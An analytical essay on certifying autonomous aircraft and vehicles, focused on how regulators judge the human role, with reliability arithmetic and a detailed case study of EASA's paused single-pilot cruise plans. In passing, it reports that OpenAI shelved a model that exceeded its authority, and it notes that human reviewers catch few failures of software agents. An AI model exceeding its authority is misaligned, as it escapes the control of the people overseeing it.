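Most of the regimes in that comparison leave open how well the human part of an operation has to work. This gap may itself hold autonomy back, because a certifier who can't judge the human role has no good basis for approving the system. The argument runs as follows:

1. A certificate needs evidence that the whole operation is acceptably safe, including the parts that people perform.
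2. People remain part of the operation, for example as pilots, remote assistants or supervisors.
3. The applicant therefore has to specify what those people contribute to safety and show that they can do it.
4. For systems that learn and have wide authority, no accepted method shows this.
5. Authorities therefore refuse approval, delay it or limit it to narrow conditions.

### The evidence for each step

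Aviation supports the claim that a certificate covers the whole operation. An aircraft's safety assessment assumes that a pilot will take over when the autopilot disconnects, so the approval is partly a judgement about pilots. The claim is weaker for road vehicles. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and Texas must approve any complete application, so a robotaxi company there can start a service without proving to anyone how well its remote staff perform.

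Nearly every operation still involves people. Even an aircraft with no pilot deals with air traffic controllers and mechanics. But safety does not necessarily depend on them at every moment. A lift's brakes work without help from its passengers, so nobody tests whether the passengers are alert. The argument applies only where someone has to notice a problem, answer a question or take over.

Authorities approved autopilots without proof of what people can do, though it seems obvious that applicants should provide it where safety depends on people. Alves and colleagues note that decades of experience with similar systems helped. A new kind of system has no such record to rely on.

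The claim that no accepted method exists is the most disputed step. In their 2018 study for NASA, Alves and colleagues examined what would change if a computer replaced one of two airline pilots. Pilots now mostly command automation, choose its modes and read its displays. Because these exchanges are simple, regulators have written little guidance on assuring them. A computer acting as second pilot would also have to question the captain's decisions and sometimes change the captain's mind. The study cites Air India flight 855, which crashed in 1978 after the pilot at the controls stuck to a wrong assessment despite other crew members' attempts to correct it.

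Software can check some parts of this teamwork, such as whether there is always someone, pilot or computer, who has accepted responsibility for flying. But the study concludes that only simulation, experiment and experience can show whether the two have productive conversations. According to the study, engineers usually verify a large requirement by splitting it into small ones and testing each. They can't do this with "the pilot stays aware of the situation", because awareness depends on the whole cockpit, so they can only test it once the parts are together.

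These are good reasons to expect the evidence to be expensive and to arrive late in a project, but they don't show that no method exists. Simulation and experience are methods that authorities already use to license pilots.

The University of York's guidance on safety cases for autonomous systems has a more obvious gap. On its *Human/machine interactions* page, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy asks developers to identify how interactions with people could make a system depart from its required behaviour. The page's practical guidance section read "To be determined" in 2024, and still did in a copy from 14 November 2025. This is a notable gap for a specialist centre, but other groups have published detailed advice, including MITRE's guide and HAIKU's 165 requirements.

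In *HUCAN*, a paper from a European research project on air traffic automation, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues list 15 assessment methods, eight of which cover human factors. In one of them, a Wizard of Oz trial, a hidden person plays the part of an AI system that engineers have not built yet. They also say no standardised method exists for aligning certification objectives with the development of an AI system as it matures.

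Certifiers therefore seem to lack agreement on which results are good enough. They can ask for a simulator trial today, but have no agreed figure for how many failures the crews must catch. EASA wrote that its 2024 concept paper was not yet "definitive or detailed guidance".

### How reliable the person has to be

Suppose a system fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the target for the whole operation is one accident in 10 million hours. If every failure that the person misses causes an accident, then

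accident rate = system's failure rate × share of failures the person misses

To meet the target, the person must catch at least 99.9% of failures. If they catch only 90%, the operation has an accident once in 100,000 hours, which is 100 times the target rate.

The table shows how the burden of proof moves between the person and the machine. The last two columns give the amount of testing needed for 95% confidence in each figure, if nothing goes wrong during the tests.

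| Share the person catches | How rarely the system must fail | Trials to show the person's share | Test hours to show the system's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | Once in 10,000 hours | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 99% | Once in 100,000 hours | 300 | 300,000 |
| 90% | Once in 1 million hours | 29 | 3 million |
| No person | Once in 10 million hours | None | 30 million |

An applicant who proves a 99.9% catch rate instead of 90% needs about 3,000 more trials with people, but 100 times fewer hours of testing on the machine. With 100 test aircraft each flying 10 hours a day, the testing would take about one month instead of about eight years. Good evidence about people could therefore speed up approval a great deal, if people are that reliable. The studies of software agents found much lower catch rates, although a trained pilot facing a loud alarm should do better than a tired reviewer.

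The calculation also assumes that the person is equally likely to catch every failure, which may be wrong. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) explain in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study for EASA, that a malfunctioning autopilot can let the aircraft drift from its target speed and cause other effects in the cockpit at the same time, which makes it harder for the pilot to recognise the right procedure.

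Suppose 2% of failures confuse the person like this, and the person catches only half of them but still catches 99.9% of the rest. The share missed is then

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.011

The operation has an accident about once in 910,000 hours, 11 times as often as is acceptable. About nine in ten accidents come from the 2% of failures that are confusing. More practice with ordinary failures would barely help, because a person who caught every ordinary failure would still have an accident once in a million hours. The designer has to make confusing failures much rarer, have the machine handle them, or give the person an independent source of information.

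A trial that included only clear failures would miss nearly all of this risk. The applicant would measure a catch rate of 99.9%, and the certifier would have no reason to doubt it.

People can also turn a harmless event into an accident. Alves and colleagues describe a crash at Nagoya in Japan in which the crew accidentally switched on the mode that abandons a landing. The first officer pushed against the controls instead of switching the mode off, and the aircraft stalled. If wrong interventions like this caused one accident in a million hours, the accident rate would be ten times the target even if the machine never failed.

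### Is the learned model the harder problem?

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that the neural network blocks approval, not the lack of interaction methods. EASA's 2024 limits support this view, because a better display would not by itself get a learned component accepted at the top two assurance levels, A and B.

In the opinion essay *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, Rivera and Dietrich (2020) also argue that the main difficulty is the software. They say current standards require developers to verify every output, which is impossible for a system that can reach its goal in endless ways. Developers can freeze one version and test it, but each later improvement then needs new approval, which can take years and cost millions of dollars. Freezing the software is a reasonable response to unpredictable learning, but it delays fixes for known faults.

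Engineers may also be unable to say exactly what the model should do. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, give the example of "pedestrian", a term nobody can define completely. Developers rely on labelled examples instead, and labels are inconsistent. In one experiment, people who labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, agreed with their earlier labels 81% of the time on average.

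York has two main methods for assuring autonomous systems and their learned components. Shahbeigi and Hawkins, who work at the university, also found that neither method explains in detail how to write safety requirements for a learned component. Because York's guidance is incomplete on the machine as well as on the people around it, the blank page on interaction is weak evidence that interaction is the bigger obstacle to certification.

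By contrast, Lanzi and colleagues left methods for assuring learned models out of their toolbox because other researchers had recently produced so many. This suggests that the field has given the model plenty of attention, but it doesn't show that any of these methods is good enough for a flight-critical system.

The two problems are also connected. The assurance level depends on how much harm a failure could do, and that depends partly on whether the crew can recover. If an applicant could show that pilots reliably catch a network's mistakes, the same network might qualify for a less demanding level. This might work for a landing aid whose output the pilot can compare with the view outside. It would not work for a network that controls the aircraft in the last second before touchdown, because the pilot could not react in time. For such functions, the objection is right and the model is the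 harder problem.

### Removing the person

Rivera and Dietrich consider people unreliable backups, so they would design aircraft that can land themselves when something fails rather than rely on a person to step in. According to Alves and colleagues, some researchers on automated driving think the interactions between people and vehicles at intermediate levels of autonomy are intractable, which would be a reason to skip those levels.

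The last row of the table shows that without a person to catch failures, the machine has to meet the whole target alone, and proving that takes 30 million hours instead of 30,000. Rivera and Dietrich therefore expected the aircraft maker Wisk, which planned to go straight to autonomy with its electric aircraft Cora, to wait longer for approval.

Even without a pilot, an aircraft's operation still involves other people, such as a firefighter who has to approach it after a crash. Removing the human operator works best for a machine that can easily reach a safe state, such as a slow delivery robot that can stop on the pavement. For an airliner, showing that the software can fly safely without a pilot is harder than showing that a pilot and the software can work together safely.

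### Counting crashes instead

Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, although there is no agreed way to assess their remote staff. Perhaps certifiers could count crashes instead.

Demonstrating safety by accumulating miles is more practical for autonomous taxis than for aircraft. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. At the 400,000 rides a week that Waymo gave in early 2026, and about 10 miles per ride, a company would cover that distance in a little over a year. It could draw conclusions about injuries sooner because they are more common than deaths.

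For an airliner, most of the 30 million accident-free hours would have to come from flights with passengers on board because, by Rushby's figures, testers can complete only about 100,000 hours.

Crash statistics measure the cars and the remote staff together, so nobody has to work out how much each contributes. But they apply only to the arrangement that produced them. If the company doubled the number of cars per assistant, its earlier miles would be much weaker evidence about the new operation. Crash statistics also provide little evidence about rare events such as the San Francisco power cut.

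The objection shows that regulators can allow a system onto the road before anyone agrees on how to assess the human role. But the company has to start driving before it has any statistics, so other road users bear part of the risk while it collects them.

### Could better methods make unsafe systems look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, for example in courts and welfare offices. He found that people are generally unable to do what these policies ask. The policies then make faulty algorithms seem safe and let the agencies and companies behind them shift responsibility to front-line staff.

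An agreed interaction method could have the same effect on certification. An applicant might run the required simulator trial, file the report and get approval for a system that people can't really supervise. This is most likely if the method specifies what the applicant has to do but not what result would mean failure. A certifier can reduce the risk by setting the pass mark before the trial and by including failures that confuse the crew in the trial.

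Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, then provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and submit both to public review. This resembles the requirement that an applicant show what people contribute. The difference is in how to regard a refusal. If people can't supervise a system well enough, refusing the certificate is right, and it is misleading to say that the lack of methods is "holding back" the system.

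### What held up approval in practice

Approval can stall for many reasons, and interaction is only sometimes the one that the authority gives.

| Case | Stated obstacle | Part played by interaction |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot in cruise on European airliners | Detecting a sick pilot, cross-checks and grogginess after sleep | Main obstacle |
| Learned components at levels A and B | How serious a failure could be | Indirect, since a crew that can recover makes a failure less serious |
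| EASA Level 3 aircraft functions | Guidance still a draft, with no AI-specific rules | One of several gaps |
| New versions of learned aircraft software | Each version needs approval again | Little, unless the update changes what the crew sees or does |
| Driverless taxis in Texas | None if the application is complete | Left mostly to the company |

OpenAI's decision to shelve a model that exceeded its authority is not in the table because no certifier took part. Only the first row fits the argument closely, so it deserves more detail.

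### The single-pilot airliner

In *extended minimum-crew operations*, one airline pilot would fly alone during cruise while the other slept. European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet, and long flights carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. Solo cruise would let airlines use fewer pilots on those flights.

Airbus and Dassault Aviation proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise. In February 2023, EASA ruled out airliners with only one pilot by 2030 but was considering solo cruise from 2027, according to Aviación al Día's *European Regulator Rules Out Single Pilot Flying by 2030* (2023). In January 2025, it postponed its decision on solo cruise to 2030, according to Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025).

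Under EASA's test, solo cruise must be at least as safe as flying with two pilots. Rutten and colleagues, from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, applied this test to about two dozen scenarios, from routine radio calls to fires, using earlier research, industry interviews, a pilot survey and two simulator experiments. They concluded in mid-2025 that nobody could currently demonstrate equal safety. Their report carries a disclaimer that its opinions are not EASA's, but the agency reached the same conclusion, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025).

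One reason was that a pilot flying alone might fall ill or fall asleep unnoticed. In a 1971 experiment, pilots took an average of 90 seconds (range 30 seconds to 4 minutes) to notice that a colleague was pretending to be subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no sensor that does as well across all the ways a pilot can become unfit. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but it would take an average of seven and a half minutes after a pilot became unfit for the next check to happen, and cargo flights have no cabin crew. Drowsiness is probably the more common danger. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period.

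A lone pilot also has nobody to check decisions. During a medical emergency in the cabin, one participant chose the wrong diversion airport, and the mistake went uncorrected until the other pilot came back. A second pilot does not always prevent mistakes, however. Alves and colleagues describe a flight into Jacksonville, Florida, on which the captain kept descending although the first officer told him several times to stop. Software therefore does not have to be perfect to match a second pilot, but Rutten and colleagues found nothing that could check all tasks and decisions.

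The remaining problem is waking the other pilot. Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, and most participants in one of the experiments found it hard to stick to a fixed recovery period before helping. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what is happening and put on a mask.

Toilet breaks are also a difficulty. The pilot would have to stay strapped in throughout the solo period, which lasted 150 minutes in the experiments, and healthy pilots use the toilet slightly more often than that.

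Some evidence is more favourable. Crews handled a simulated engine fire as well after an interrupted solo period as at other times. But few crews took part, and the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. European guidance also accepts naps of up to 45 minutes while the other pilot flies, so pilots already fly alone sometimes.

The case strongly supports the claim that an applicant has to show what people contribute, and that an authority will delay if nobody can. It gives less support to the claim that methods are missing. The researchers had simulators, a survey and, most importantly, the two-pilot crew as a benchmark, and these were enough to reach a negative answer. The bigger gaps were in technology, such as the lack of a sensor that detects a sick pilot as quickly as a colleague does.

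Manufacturers also gave no details of the systems that would support the lone pilot, as Rutten and colleagues repeatedly note, so nobody could estimate how well those systems work. The finding that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated" is therefore partly due to what the manufacturers did not disclose. The same questions would arise if every computer on board followed fixed rules, so the case does not depend on machine learning.

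Union pressure may have contributed to EASA's decision to pause its work. The pause followed strong opposition from pilots' unions, according to AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025). These included the Air Line Pilots Association, which has an interest in keeping two pilots. But union pressure doesn't account for the simulator results or the lack of a good enough sensor.

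The pilots' union ALPA reports in its *RCO Update* (2025) that EASA had shifted the focus of its rulemaking to "Smart Cockpits" by November 2025. If manufacturers introduce the new technology while two pilots are still on board, they can use the second pilot to check how well it works. For example, they could run a drowsiness detector on ordinary flights and compare its alerts with what the other pilot notices.

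Sudden, complete incapacitation is too rare for manufacturers to test its detection on ordinary flights. Rutten and colleagues put its probability at about one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65, presumably per flight hour, so manufacturers would need actors to feign it in simulators. They could still use ordinary flights to measure how often the system raises a false alarm. In solo cruise, every false alarm would wake the other pilot, who might then be too tired to help with a real emergency.
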